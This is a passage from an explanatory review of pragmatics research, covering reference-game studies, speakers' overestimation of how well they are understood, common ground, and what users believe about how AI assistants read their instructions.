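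They repeated the experiment with 3,374 people and compared the Rational Speech Act model with a simpler model of a literal listener, who chooses among the objects that fit the word according to how much each stands out. They measured how much each object stands out by asking other people which one a speaker probably meant after saying something incomprehensible. The simpler model's predictions correlated with listeners' choices at 0.89 and the Rational Speech Act model's at 0.87, a small but statistically significant difference.

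One type of display shows how the full model can fit well even when nobody reasons as it describes. Given two identical blue boots, a blue mitt and the word "blue", 79% of people chose the mitt, which stands out because it is the only one of its kind. A pragmatic listener should lean towards the boots, because a speaker who meant the mitt would have said "mitt". The full model also predicted the mitt, but only because it includes the same measure of what stands out, which outweighed the part about the speaker's reasoning.

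With a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, "blue" should point to the blue boot, because a speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt". Listeners chose the blue boot 49% of the time, no better than guessing between the two blue objects. In two further experiments, the figure rose to 64% and 61%. The blue boot was also the pragmatic answer when the word was "boot", but only 45% and 37% chose it. One of these experiments framed the task as helping to defuse a supervillain's bomb. People found this more engaging but did not reason noticeably better.

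Speakers did much better on the same displays. When describing the blue mitt, 94% chose "mitt" over "blue", and 90% chose "green" over "boot" for the green boot. Most people therefore took a step of reasoning when they sent a message, but listeners seldom assumed that speakers had done so.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it. People judging which object stood out were guessing what a speaker would mean, so the simpler model may already include some reasoning about speakers. Each person also answered only one question, so they had no chance to get used to an odd task.

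### Speakers and listeners over many rounds

Degen and Franke, in *Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions* (2012), gave each person 36 rounds, using monsters and robots in hats and scarves instead of coloured shapes. Their 2016 study used 66 rounds and more people. Mayn and Demberg, in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026), then repeated the listener's half of the game with coloured shapes and 254 people. The table shows the share of choices that matched the pragmatic answer. Guessing between the two plausible options would give about 50%.

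| Participants | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners, 2012 | 79% | 54% |
| Listeners, 2016 | 77% | 57% |
| Listeners, 2026 | 72% | 62% |
| Speakers, 2012 | 95% | 50% |
| Speakers, 2016 | 82% | 53% |

The speaker's task in a simple round takes one step. To get a literal listener to pick the red circle in the first example, the speaker only has to see that "circle" fits one object and "red" fits two. In 2012, three-quarters of the speakers got every simple round right.

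The complex rounds test whether speakers rely on the listener to reason. Suppose the speaker wants the listener to pick the red circle from a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle. "Red" and "circle" work equally well with a literal listener, since each fits two objects. But "circle" is the only message available for the blue circle, so a listener who takes one step will favor the blue circle and pick the red one only a third of the time. "Red" works half the time with this listener, and always works with one who takes two steps and expects the speaker to send the best message. A speaker who trusts the listener to reason should always send "red". In both studies, speakers sent the two messages about equally often.

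Degen and Franke suggest that this difference between speakers and listeners depends on when each can be sure of success. A listener can be sure after two steps in both simple and complex rounds, while a speaker needs one step in a simple round and three in a complex one. Writing an instruction for a pragmatic reader also takes three steps, and speakers in these games showed almost no sign of reasoning that far.

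### Different people behind one average

On average, listeners in these games behave much as the Rational Speech Act model predicts. With α at 1, the model predicts 75% in the simple display and 60% in the complex one, and all three groups of listeners came within six points of both figures. When Franke and Degen fitted the model to their averages for speakers and listeners, the correlation was 0.997.

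Franke and Degen then looked at each person separately. Their second model assumes that each person is a fixed type who takes zero, one or two steps, and it estimates how common each type is. This model can fit any data at least as well as one that treats everyone alike, so a better fit alone would not be evidence for it. They therefore compared how well the two models predicted the data in advance, which penalises unnecessary flexibility.

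| Type | Estimated share of listeners | Estimated share of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 30% | 12% |
| One step | 56% | 84% |
| Two steps | 14% | 4% |

For listeners, the mixed model was favored by tens of billions to one, even over a version of the uniform model that let 5% of people differ from the rest. Speakers were more alike. A model in which 95% of them take exactly one step did slightly better than the mixed model, but raising that share to 99% made its performance much worse.

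The averages looked so good because a group of listeners with different strategies can produce nearly the same average in complex rounds as a group in which everyone takes two steps and is rather unsure of the answer. If every listener followed their own strategy without error, the estimated mixture would give the pragmatic answer in 85% of simple rounds and 57% of complex ones. Franke and Degen observed 77% and 57%.

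The shares are less certain. With 51 listeners, the two-step share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 24%. When Mayn and Demberg sorted their 254 people by performance, about 34% looked literal, 26% looked like one-step listeners and 40% like two-step listeners. Part of the difference between these results may come from the pictures. Mayn and Demberg's *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023) showed that some people got the right answer because of superficial resemblances in the monster and robot pictures.

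It is also doubtful that one-step listeners reason the way the model describes. L1 is supposed to favour the red square because a speaker who picks messages at random would send "red" for it more often. But when Mayn and colleagues told participants in an earlier experiment that the speaker was a simple program that picked messages at random, the participants split their answers evenly, like literal listeners. People who solve only the simple display may instead be asking why the speaker did not send the clearer message, then losing track when the display gets harder. If so, calling them "one-step" tells us which problems they can solve but doesn't tell us how many steps of reasoning they use.

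Mayn and Demberg also tested which abilities correlate with pragmatic answers. People did better if they were good at logical puzzles, including trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, or at working out what characters in a story were thinking and feeling. Working memory made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in strategic games.

People with low scores may still be capable of deeper reasoning. In *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026) propose that people start with the way of interpreting a message that takes the least effort, and try harder ones only when experience gives them a reason to. In their experiment, people who persisted longer in looking for ways to solve a task also gave more pragmatic answers. Scores in a reference game therefore depend on both what people can work out and how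 much effort they think the task deserves.

### The same message from an adult or a child

In Mayn, Loy and Demberg's *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025), two groups of listeners interpreted identical messages. One group thought the sender was another adult, and the other thought it was a 4-year-old at a local kindergarten. All the critical rounds were simple, such as judging whether "red" meant a red square or a red triangle. People divided 100 points among three objects according to how likely each was to be the one meant. Afterwards they explained how they had divided the points in one of the critical rounds.

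The pragmatic answer received 70.8 points on average when the message came from an adult and 57.3 when it came from a child. However, the children in the story were sending messages to an alien, so people might have been reacting to the alien. A second experiment with 160 people replaced the alien with photographs of a 4-year-old. The averages were 70.7 for adults and 62.2 for children, so the effect was smaller but still there.

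The adult average of 70.8 falls between the model's predictions of 67% for a one-step listener and 75% for a two-step listener with α at 1. People's explanations suggest that this average combines some who strongly favoured the pragmatic answer with others who guessed. Of the 40 adults, 17 explained the inference correctly and gave the pragmatic answer 88 points on average. Another four explained it but allowed for a careless speaker, and they averaged 87.5. Sixteen said they had guessed between the two red objects, which corresponds to about 50 points. Together these 37 people would average 71.5, although none of the three groups was near that figure.

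Treating everyone alike would also misrepresent what people believe about speakers. Mayn and colleagues describe a listener who believes there is a probability w that the speaker always sends the best message, and that otherwise the speaker picks a true message at random. This listener should give the pragmatic answer a probability of 2/(3 − w), which rises from 67% when w is 0 to 100% when w is 1. If the adult average of 70.8 points reflected a belief that everyone shared, w would be about 0.18, which would mean adults have a very low opinion of other adults as speakers. The 88 points from those who explained the inference correctly imply a w of about 0.73.

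The child averages are below 67, so no value of w can produce them. Some people must have been reading literally or making mistakes with the probabilities. In the first experiment, 23 of the 39 people in the child group guessed, and only 6 explained the inference correctly. Some people also seem to have made mistakes with the probabilities. One person thought there was a 25% chance that the child had gone by colour alone, and people who reasoned this way tended to give the other red object 25 points. But a child who picks at random still sends the best message half the time, so the formula gives that object only 11 points.

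Doubts about the child made even people who understood the inference trust it less. In the second experiment, those who explained it correctly gave the pragmatic answer 85 points when the sender was an adult and 76 when it was a child. The sender also had to be easy to picture, since the researchers found no clear effect in a version that mentioned the child but included neither the alien nor the photographs. A one-line description of a partner may therefore do little to change how people interpret their messages. Researchers have also run a version of the study involving ChatGPT.

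### From coloured shapes to instructions

A user who gives an assistant an instruction is the speaker, so the results for speakers matter most for predicting what users write. The behavior of human listeners is weak evidence of how an assistant will read an instruction. Most speakers picked the message that would work best with a literal reader, as a user does by adding "keep the invoices" to the folder request. Few relied on the listener to reason, as a user does by mentioning only the audit.

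But people can rely on a pragmatic reader without thinking through the steps. Duff and colleagues describe a bakery that sells plain apple pie, apple pie with a crumb topping, and Black Forest cake. A customer who orders "apple pie" gets the plain one, because someone who wanted the topping would have mentioned it. The customer may just have learned that short orders work. Similarly, a user may leave out the invoices because colleagues have always understood such requests. Reference games that use unfamiliar objects and pair strangers remove most of these habits, so they probably underestimate how often people leave something for the reader to infer.

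Unlike the folder request, the games limit the speaker to a fixed list of messages. This creates ambiguity that a user could remove by typing a few more words. But the list also lets the listener see exactly which messages the speaker chose not to send, which seems to help. In an earlier experiment that did not restrict the messages, listeners failed at complex inferences, and Degen and Franke suggest that their own listeners did slightly better than chance because they knew the alternatives. In this respect, the games may make pragmatic reading look easier than it is with real instructions.

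In the games, everything relevant is also on the screen, but the folder request depends on facts about the office that it doesn't state. A reader who doesn't know those facts can take all the right steps and still delete the wrong files.

Franke and Degen warn that their results may not carry over to other uses of language, and they leave open whether someone who takes two steps in one task also does so in another. In strategic games, the number of steps a person took varied a good deal from one game to the next. The proportions of people at each depth in these studies are therefore a better guide to an assistant's users as a group than to any one user, who may word one request carefully and write the next in a hurry.

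## How well do people foresee how their words will be understood?

A speaker can think about the listener and still misjudge what the listener will understand. Unlike a speaker in a reference game, someone writing an instruction has to estimate what the reader knows, and further reasoning doesn't correct a bad estimate. If a user wrongly assumes that the assistant can tell which files in a shared folder are final, any further reasoning about how the assistant will interpret the instruction builds on that mistake.

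*Audience design* is psychologists' term for adjusting what one says to what one believes the listener knows and can work out. It relies on *common ground*, the knowledge that both partners share and know they share. Speakers make an egocentric error when they treat something only they know, see or feel as if the listener shared it.

### Speakers expect too much of their listeners

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly asked 40 speakers to say 16 ambiguous sentences to a listener and convey an assigned meaning for each. For example, in "Angela killed the man with the gun", either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speakers knew all the sentences were ambiguous. After saying each one, speakers turned away so they couldn't see the listener's face, and judged whether the listener had understood.

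Speakers thought the listener had understood 72% of the time, but listeners understood only 61% of the time. Speakers mostly erred by overestimating how well they were understood. When listeners misunderstood, speakers thought they had been understood 46% of the time, but when listeners understood, speakers thought they had been misunderstood only 12% of the time. (The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, but the percentages only add up as given here.) Listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they couldn't help spot the errors.

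One explanation is the "curse of knowledge": people who know what a message means find it hard to imagine not knowing. To test this, Keysar and Henly told 37 other people the intended meanings and played them recordings of the speakers. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure, so knowing the meaning cannot be the whole explanation. Keysar suggested that speaking leaves people less attention for checking how they sound, and that speakers give themselves credit for the pauses and stresses they put in.

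A listener's presence may also make speakers overconfident. Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010), in *Listeners influence speakers' perceived communication effectiveness*, found that speakers overestimated their success when a listener was present but not when they read sentences alone. If this were the only cause of overconfidence, people typing by themselves should predict fairly well how their messages will be understood.

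Studies of email suggest that people overestimate how well readers will recognise their tone. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism Over E-Mail*, had students send a partner sarcastic and serious statements, either by email or in a voice recording. The senders expected the partner to recognise the tone about 78% of the time in both cases. Partners recognised it 73% of the time by voice but only 56% by email, where guessing would give 50%. The senders did not allow for the missing tone of voice in email, probably because they "heard" the sarcasm in their own heads as they typed.

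Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, ran a larger test with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers, who earned rewards for success. Speakers tried to convey one of four possible meanings of each phrase. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express suspicion of an affair, suspicion of a planned surprise, anger at someone arriving half an hour late, or ordinary curiosity. The partners sat back to back, so listeners could hear the speaker but not see them. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Speakers thought the figure was 70%, and listeners thought it was 85%.

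The speakers also predicted how well Americans who knew no Chinese would do with a recording. They allowed for the language barrier by lowering their estimate to 50%, but this was still too optimistic, as the Americans got only 35% right.

| Experiment | Speakers expected listeners to understand | Listeners understood |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentences, face to face | 72% | 61% |
| Tone in a voice recording | 78% | 73% |
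| Tone in an email | 78% | 56% |
| Ambiguous phrases, shared language | 70% | 44% |
| Ambiguous phrases, no shared language | 50% | 35% |

The researchers chose these messages because they were ambiguous, and gave listeners almost no context, so the right-hand column is a poor guide to how often ordinary requests fail. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Outside the laboratory it could be narrower, because speakers who choose their own words may avoid some ambiguities, or wider, because the experimenters warned these speakers and nobody warns people who are writing an email. Lau and colleagues think their results apply most directly to one-way messages such as emails and notes, because people in conversation can notice and correct misunderstandings. An instruction to an assistant is also a one-way message until the assistant replies.

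In the Mandarin pairs, speakers' confidence was only weakly related to listeners' accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.23. Both partners thought they had succeeded in 61% of rounds, and they were wrong in about half of those. Familiarity may make overconfidence worse. Lau and colleagues cite earlier work in which speakers overestimated their success even more with close friends, and *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports that Italian listeners were more confident, and overestimated their understanding more, when they heard Spanish than when they heard a distant Chinese dialect.

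People also misjudge how well they will be understood when they pass on work they care about. Lau and colleagues describe a hospital study by Chang and others (2010), in which junior doctors going off shift briefed the junior doctors taking over. For 60% of the patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the information that the outgoing doctor considered most important. Yet the doctors rated the quality of these handovers highly. They shared a profession, a hospital and a list of patients, far more than the listeners in the laboratory had.

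### The illusion of transparency

People also overestimate how well others can read their unspoken thoughts and feelings. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec named this mistake in *The illusion of transparency* (1998). In one of their experiments, liars expected nearly half of the others to spot the lie, but about a quarter did. People hiding their disgust at a foul-tasting drink or their concern in a staged emergency also overestimated how much others could tell.

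The psychologists attribute this to anchoring. People start from how strongly they feel something themselves, then adjust too little for the fact that others cannot feel it. On this account, people who make the error have still considered the other person's point of view.

Negotiating is closer to giving an instruction than hiding a feeling is, because negotiators sometimes want the other side to know their preferences. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners could discern them. A further study ruled out the curse of knowledge as the only cause. A user who cares a great deal about the invoices may likewise feel that a request conveys their importance without mentioning them.

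The illusion can weaken when people learn about it. PsyBlog's *The Illusion of Transparency* describes a study in which nervous speakers gave better speeches after hearing that they did not look as nervous as they felt. The study measured how well people spoke, not whether they became better at predicting what an audience would understand.

### When do speakers consider the listener?

The errors described so far are in how people judge a message they have already produced. Psychologists have also debated for three decades whether speakers consider the listener while planning what to say.

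Keysar and Horton (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, tested whether speakers consider what their listener can see. Suppose a speaker has to describe a triangle and can also see a smaller one. If the listener can see both, "the big triangle" is helpful. If the listener can't see the smaller one, "the triangle" is enough, and "big" may be puzzling because there is nothing to compare it with. According to *Common Ground*, a set of University of Edinburgh teaching pages on pragmatics, speakers with unlimited time said "big" only when the listener could see both triangles. Under time pressure, they did not take account of what the listener could see.

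The experimenters concluded that speakers first plan an utterance from their own point of view, then check it against common ground and repair it if they have time. Trying harder doesn't always help. The Edinburgh pages describe an experiment by Wardlow Lane and Liersch (2012) in which speakers could earn points or cash by keeping the hidden object secret. The rewards made them more likely to reveal it by saying "big".

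Other researchers think that people take the listener into account from the start. Galati and Brennan (2010) contrast the two positions. In one, speakers first plan an utterance from their own perspective and use social information only to adjust it afterward. In the other, social information is one of several influences that shape the utterance together.

*Evidence of Perspective-Taking Constraints in Children's On-Line Reference Resolution* reports that 5- and 6-year-olds were sensitive to their partner's perspective when they spoke, and also used common ground while listening to a sentence. This is evidence against the theory that everyone starts egocentrically and corrects later, because young children are poor at late corrections and should therefore make many egocentric errors if the theory is right.

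Adults also use what a speaker can see to interpret an instruction. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) showed listeners a big and a small duck and a big and a small box, with the small box hidden from the speaker. The speaker then began an instruction with "the big...". To the listener, this could refer to either the duck or the box, but the speaker could see only one box and had no reason to call it big. Listeners looked towards the big duck before they heard the noun. Brown-Schmidt, Gunlogson and Tanenhaus (2008) found that listeners who heard a question looked at objects that only they could see. This makes sense because people usually ask about what they do not know.

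These two experiments concern listeners, who may find it easier than speakers to consider a partner's view. The evidence on speakers is more mixed. In *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, people took turns giving and following instructions to move objects around a grid. They tended to copy the sentence structure their partner had just used, which saves the speaker effort. But they added clarifying words more often when the arrangement of objects made an instruction ambiguous. Taking turns may have reminded them what it is like to receive an unclear instruction, and people who only give instructions don't get that reminder.

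### Weighing two points of view

A model that gives some weight to each point of view can account for both sets of findings. In the triangle example, the chance that a speaker says "big" would be:

P("big") = w × P(own view) + (1 − w) × P(shared view)

Here P(own view) is how likely the speaker would be to say "big" if only their own view mattered, P(shared view) is how likely it would be if only the objects both can see mattered, and w is the weight on the speaker's own view. Suppose the small triangle is hidden from the listener, P(own view) is 90%, and P(shared view) is 10%. If w is 0.6, the speaker says "big" 58% of the time. An observer could describe this speaker as egocentric, because they say "big" so often, or as considerate, because they say it well below 90% of the time. The dispute is then about how large the weight is and what changes it.

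In *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller applied this kind of model to conversations in which each person both spoke and listened. People gave their own view more weight than their partner's when speaking, but gave the partner's view more weight when listening. In both roles they relied more on the partner's view as the conversation went on. But they showed little sign of adapting to their particular partner's way of using language.

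The results for speakers are the less encouraging ones, and they matter most for instructions because the user is the speaker. Users probably give more weight to their own view than to the assistant's, and when a request opens the conversation, they have not yet begun to shift towards the assistant's view. This assumes that users treat an assistant roughly as they treat a person, which depends on what they believe about the assistant.

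Both sides now agree that adults can use common ground, often quickly, but do so imperfectly because their own knowledge still influences what they say, even when they know the listener lacks it. Time pressure strengthens this influence, and experience with a partner can reduce it. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether there is a brief egocentric stage at the start. That matters for theories of how the mind plans speech, but much less for someone typing a request, who has time to reread it, although rereading helps only if the writer can see what is missing.

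### Omissions that speakers intend and omissions they miss

People leave details out of instructions for two reasons that are easy to confuse. They may have the detail in mind and expect the listener to supply it (a deliberate omission), or they may not realise that the listener needs it (an unnoticed omission).

Deliberate omissions are a normal part of good communication. Galati and Brennan had 20 people tell the same cartoon story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. Speakers mentioned fewer events and gave less detail when retelling it to someone who had already heard it than when retelling it to someone new. They were repeating themselves in both cases, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the difference. Galati and Brennan point out that this adjustment takes very little modelling of the listener, because speakers only need to know whether the listener has heard the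 story.

Simple records like this can also lead people to leave things out without noticing. According to one account in the Edinburgh pages, information feels shared when people associate it strongly enough with their partner in memory, and they do not normally look up what they share. A user who discussed the audit with an assistant last week may therefore not mention it today, even though the assistant may have no record of that conversation.

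A user who expects a literal reader has good reason to avoid deliberate omissions, because such a reader will not fill them in. But this expectation doesn't help the user notice accidental omissions. Suppose such a user writes "delete every file marked draft and keep the invoices". A signed contract still has "draft" in its file name because nobody renamed it, but the user has thought of it as the contract for months and so doesn't think to exclude it. A literal reader would then delete the signed contract.

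Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a case with higher stakes. A head of state asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to a defence ministry, but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out, because the difference seems too obvious to mention. The assistant picks the more consequential reading, and its draft gives no sign that there was another.

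A short request is limited evidence of how the user expects it to be read, because the two kinds of omission can look the same. A user who leaves out the invoices may trust the assistant to read pragmatically, or may equally have written for a literal reader and missed something. Both users want the invoices kept, so an assistant has reason to look for missing details whichever kind of reader the user expects. How much it should then infer from an omission is a separate question.

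None of these experiments measured how many of the gaps in real instructions are deliberate. The speakers in Keysar and Henly's study knew their sentences were ambiguous and still overestimated how clear they had made them, which suggests that people often leave gaps without noticing, even when they are trying to be clear. Deliberate omissions can also fail when the speaker overestimates what the listener can work out.

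In conversation, people catch many of these misunderstandings as they go. Abbaschian cites research by Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) in which someone stopped to clear something up about once every 1.4 minutes. An assistant that goes straight from the request to the finished folder gives the user no chance to do this, and the user may discover the misunderstanding only when the auditors ask for the contract.

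## What do users believe about how an AI reads their instructions?

People can guess how a colleague will interpret a request partly by imagining how they would interpret it themselves. They don't know what it is like to be an AI, so they rely on what they have heard about it, how it presents itself and what it did last time. A partner model is the set of beliefs someone forms about a partner's knowledge, ability and willingness to cooperate. Two users can send an assistant the same request with quite different partner models. Some users expect the assistant to go only by their words, and others rely on it to work out what they mean.

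### Writing for a "literal executor"

The clearest evidence of users who expect an AI to read instructions literally comes from people who use AI a great deal. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 professionals to imagine managing a team with a new member and to describe a project that would take the newcomer a few months. Each person described the same project once for a human colleague and once for an AI, with 20 minutes for each version and no advice on how to write it. The researchers varied which version came first. They described the AI as competent, able to search the internet, run code and write documents, and powered by the latest models, which were then Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. No AI carried out the projects. The researchers studied what people wrote and how they explained it afterwards.

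The 16 people wrote an average of 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. All of them told the AI in detail what to produce, and eight told it which sources to use. Many also set points at which it had to stop and report. For the colleague, they explained why the project mattered, suggested directions and left the method open. One man planning a home renovation listed building departments, local records and social media posts for the AI to consult. He said that for a person he would keep the first two paragraphs and delete the rest.

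In interviews, participants described an AI that follows the letter of an instruction but not its spirit. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple. The user who adds "keep the invoices" to the folder request is reasoning the same way. Another participant told the AI to report every day and otherwise explore as widely as it saw fit. Nobody gave a human colleague that kind of permission, which is only worth writing for a reader who would otherwise do just what the instructions list.

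However, participants gave two other reasons for writing more to the AI. They assumed that a colleague already had much of the background from being hired and joining the team, whereas the AI would need to be given it, as would even a reader who was excellent at inferring intent. They also thought that a colleague's attention was limited and the AI's was not, so they shortened only the colleague's version. The study did not separate these reasons from the expectation of a literal reading, so the extra length does not measure how literally people expect an AI to read.

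The participants wrote step-by-step instructions because they thought they had to, not because they wanted the AI to read them literally. They hoped it would question their goals, point out ambiguities and push back on a bad plan, without needing the politeness and encouragement that a colleague expects.

A sample of sixteen people from one institution cannot show how common this belief is. The researchers recruited early adopters, mostly engineers, researchers and designers, whose jobs already involve writing specifications. They did not record how well AI had worked for each person before. A months-long project also calls for more explicit instructions than tidying a folder. Petridis and colleagues expect the beliefs to be more widespread than the writing style, since a non-technical user with the same doubts might write informally or not delegate the work. They also think users may give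 looser instructions as they come to trust an AI, as managers do with new employees, but a one-hour session could not test this.

### What ordinary users leave out

People with less experience of AI seem to expect it to understand them as another person would. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which non-experts applied expectations from human conversation when they wrote prompts. It also describes experiments in which people overestimated AI agents' abilities relative to their own. Participants tended to think of separate agents as one general intelligence, even after seeing evidence against this. Users with these beliefs have little reason to explain in detail what they want.

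People leave a lot out of their instructions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) mentions a study in which people hired to convey complete instructions through a chat interface did so only 34% of the time. Real users are often unsure what they want, but the researchers had given these workers every detail, so uncertainty doesn't explain the omissions. However, hired workers don't have to live with the result and may take less care. The figure also doesn't show whether people left details out because they trusted the machine to infer them or because they missed them.

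The details users leave out give some hint of how they think an AI reads their instructions. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) examines incomplete questions put to models that process both images and text, and uses GPT-5.1 to rewrite them so that a reader could understand them without any other context. The rewriting rules require the model to restore the subject, the situation, the names of people and places, and whatever "this" or "here" refers to. Writers can easily overlook these details because they can see them or already have them in mind, and leaving them out would be reasonable when talking to someone in the same room.

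A user who writes a short prompt may not have any belief about how the assistant will interpret it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) argues that missing detail matters less to ordinary users than to developers, because a user's prompt only has to produce one satisfactory response at some point in the exchange. A user can type a few words, see what comes back and correct it, without having to predict how the assistant will read the request. This works better for drafting an email than for changing files in a folder, where the first attempt may delete something.

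### Who should do the interpretive work?

Experiments that change only who or what people think their partner is give better evidence about beliefs than real prompts do. The earlier ones found that people made an extra effort to accommodate computers. *Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024) describes an experiment by Branigan and others (2011) in which people reused a partner's words for things more with a computer than with a person, and more with an old computer than with a modern one.

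Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011) studied how people interpret ambiguous instructions about space. For example, if a partner sitting across the table asks for "the folder on the right", the listener has to decide whose right the partner means. More people adopted the partner's viewpoint when they believed the partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person. People took longer to respond when the two viewpoints differed more, so considering the partner's viewpoint took some effort. Duran and colleagues concluded that people put more effort into reaching mutual understanding when they think their partner is less able to contribute to it.

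Ten years later, *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (Loy and Demberg, 2023) reported the opposite result. Its three similar experiments ran online in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The partner's recorded voice asked for one of two identical objects on a table, and the listener moved one of them to the partner. The first two experiments compared a supposed human with a supposed computer. In the third, everyone had a computer partner, which appeared either old-fashioned and basic or modern and advanced. The table gives the share of listeners who used mainly their own viewpoint or mainly the partner's when they sat opposite each other. The rest mixed the two viewpoints.

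| Experiment | Supposed partner | Listener's own viewpoint | Partner's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Human | 81% | 13% |
| Left and right | Computer | 89% | 9% |
| Front and back | Human | 8% | 86% |
| Front and back | Computer | 31% | 64% |
| Both kinds | Basic computer | 38% | 22% |
| Both kinds | Modern computer | 60% | 13% |

Listeners were more egocentric with a computer than with a human, and more so with the modern computer than with the basic one. Loy and Demberg suggest that people now expect a capable machine to have already adapted to them, so that its "right" means their right. As in the older findings, people accommodated a basic computer more than an advanced one, but how much they accommodate computers in general relative to humans seems to have changed.

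The exact percentages mean little outside this task. Switching from "left" and "right" to "front" and "back" changed the results far more than switching partners did, probably because people find left and right harder to reverse. In the first two experiments, the researchers excluded 289 of the 1,032 recruits because they doubted that the partner or the interaction was genuine. The third experiment avoided this problem because it had no pretend human, but listeners found its basic computer's voice slightly harder to understand, which may have made them more attentive. Listeners who chose their own right could have either trusted the partner or not thought about the partner at all.

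Users giving instructions are speakers, and Loy and Demberg review several studies of speakers whose results changed over time. In a 2001 study, people directing a robot often spelled out a route, such as driving one metre ahead and then rolling forward a bit, when they could have named the object they wanted it to reach. In another, some people stood up from their chairs to see the room from the robot's position. In a 2014 study by Carlson and others, which used figures in a virtual room, people instead described an object's location from their own viewpoint more often for a robot than for a human figure, and used fewer words. Other recent studies found no difference, or found that people still adapted more to robots than to humans.

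The early robot instructions closely resemble the specifications that professionals wrote for AI in the study by Petridis and colleagues, even though the professionals were writing about far more capable machines. Task difficulty may explain the similarity, since people may trust a computer to tell left from right but doubt that it can choose a suitable database. No experiment has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of task.

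### Ability and cooperation are different beliefs

The way an experimenter presents a computer can change how people speak to it, even if its abilities stay the same. Peña and others (2023) had people name objects on a grid for a partner to pick out. The partner could not see some of the objects. Mayn and colleagues report that people took more account of what the partner could see when they thought the partner was human rather than a computer. The difference disappeared when the experimenters presented the computer as a collaborator with the same goal, separate from the system running the experiment.

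People make egocentric errors even when a computer is presented as an independent partner. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) repeated the naming task with about 60 people and a computer voice. Saying "the small bone" helps only when the listener can also see a larger bone, but speakers said "small" nearly as readily when only they could see the larger one. People make the same error with human listeners.

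The voice in that experiment either spoke fluently or hesitated with "uh" and "um". By the end, people rated the fluent voice as less competent and dependable than they had expected, but not the hesitant one. They did not clearly differ in how they phrased their own descriptions for the two voices. People's beliefs about a machine can therefore change without any obvious change in what they say to it.

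Mayn and colleagues found a sharper mismatch between stated beliefs and behaviour. They repeated the reference game that had used adult and child senders, but told 40 new participants that the messages came from ChatGPT 3.5. On average, participants gave 60.4 of the 100 points to the pragmatic answer, such as the red square rather than the red circle for "red", compared with 70.8 for the same messages from an adult and about 57 from a 4-year-old.

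Afterwards the researchers showed participants the task from the sender's side, explained the reasoning that leads to the best message, and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could reason that way. The average rating was 4.05 out of 5. Most of those who gave the maximum rating had interpreted ChatGPT's messages almost literally a few minutes earlier.

One explanation is that many participants hadn't worked out the inference themselves. Twenty of the 40 said they had guessed, and they may have thought about ChatGPT's ability only once the questionnaire explained the puzzle. The average supports this explanation because, as with the child sender, it is below the 67 points that even a randomly chosen message would justify. Some people must therefore have read the message literally, whatever they thought of ChatGPT. But failing to see the inference doesn't explain why participants did better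 with an adult sender, since they faced the same puzzle.

The other explanation is that people thought ChatGPT could choose helpful messages but did not assume it was trying to. Grice's account of implicature depends on that assumption. If a speaker isn't trying to be understood, the listener has no reason to ask why it said "red" and not "circle". The participants knew only that ChatGPT had generated the messages, so reading them may have felt less like a conversation than reading messages from another person. The comparison is between groups recruited for different experiments, and the ChatGPT group had little experience with the system. Mayn and colleagues did not ask people directly whether they thought ChatGPT was cooperating.

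The distinction also applies to instructions. A user who believes an assistant could work out why the audit matters, but will act without considering it, will write "keep the invoices". So will a user who thinks the assistant is incapable of working it out. Some professionals in Petridis and colleagues' study held something like the first belief. They thought an AI's training to follow instructions made it carry on despite uncertainty, not necessarily that it was unable to notice the uncertainty. Proof of greater intelligence would reassure the second user but not necessarily the first, who would need to see the assistant stop and ask.

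### What people expect from AI opponents

Strategic games provide a separate measure of how clever people think a model is. For *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player version of the two-thirds beauty contest in April 2024. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half the students chose a lower number against the models, and just over a third chose a higher one.

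Much of the difference came from students who chose 0. Three did so against people and 11 against the models. Of those 11, six explained that the models could reason their way to 0 or would already know the game. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone shared the prize. This was odd, because the game offers no joint gain from cooperating, and any number would produce a three-way tie if everyone chose it. It suggests that some people expect AI to be helpful even in situations where helpfulness has no role, whereas people reading ChatGPT's messages in the reference game seemed unsure whether it was trying to help.

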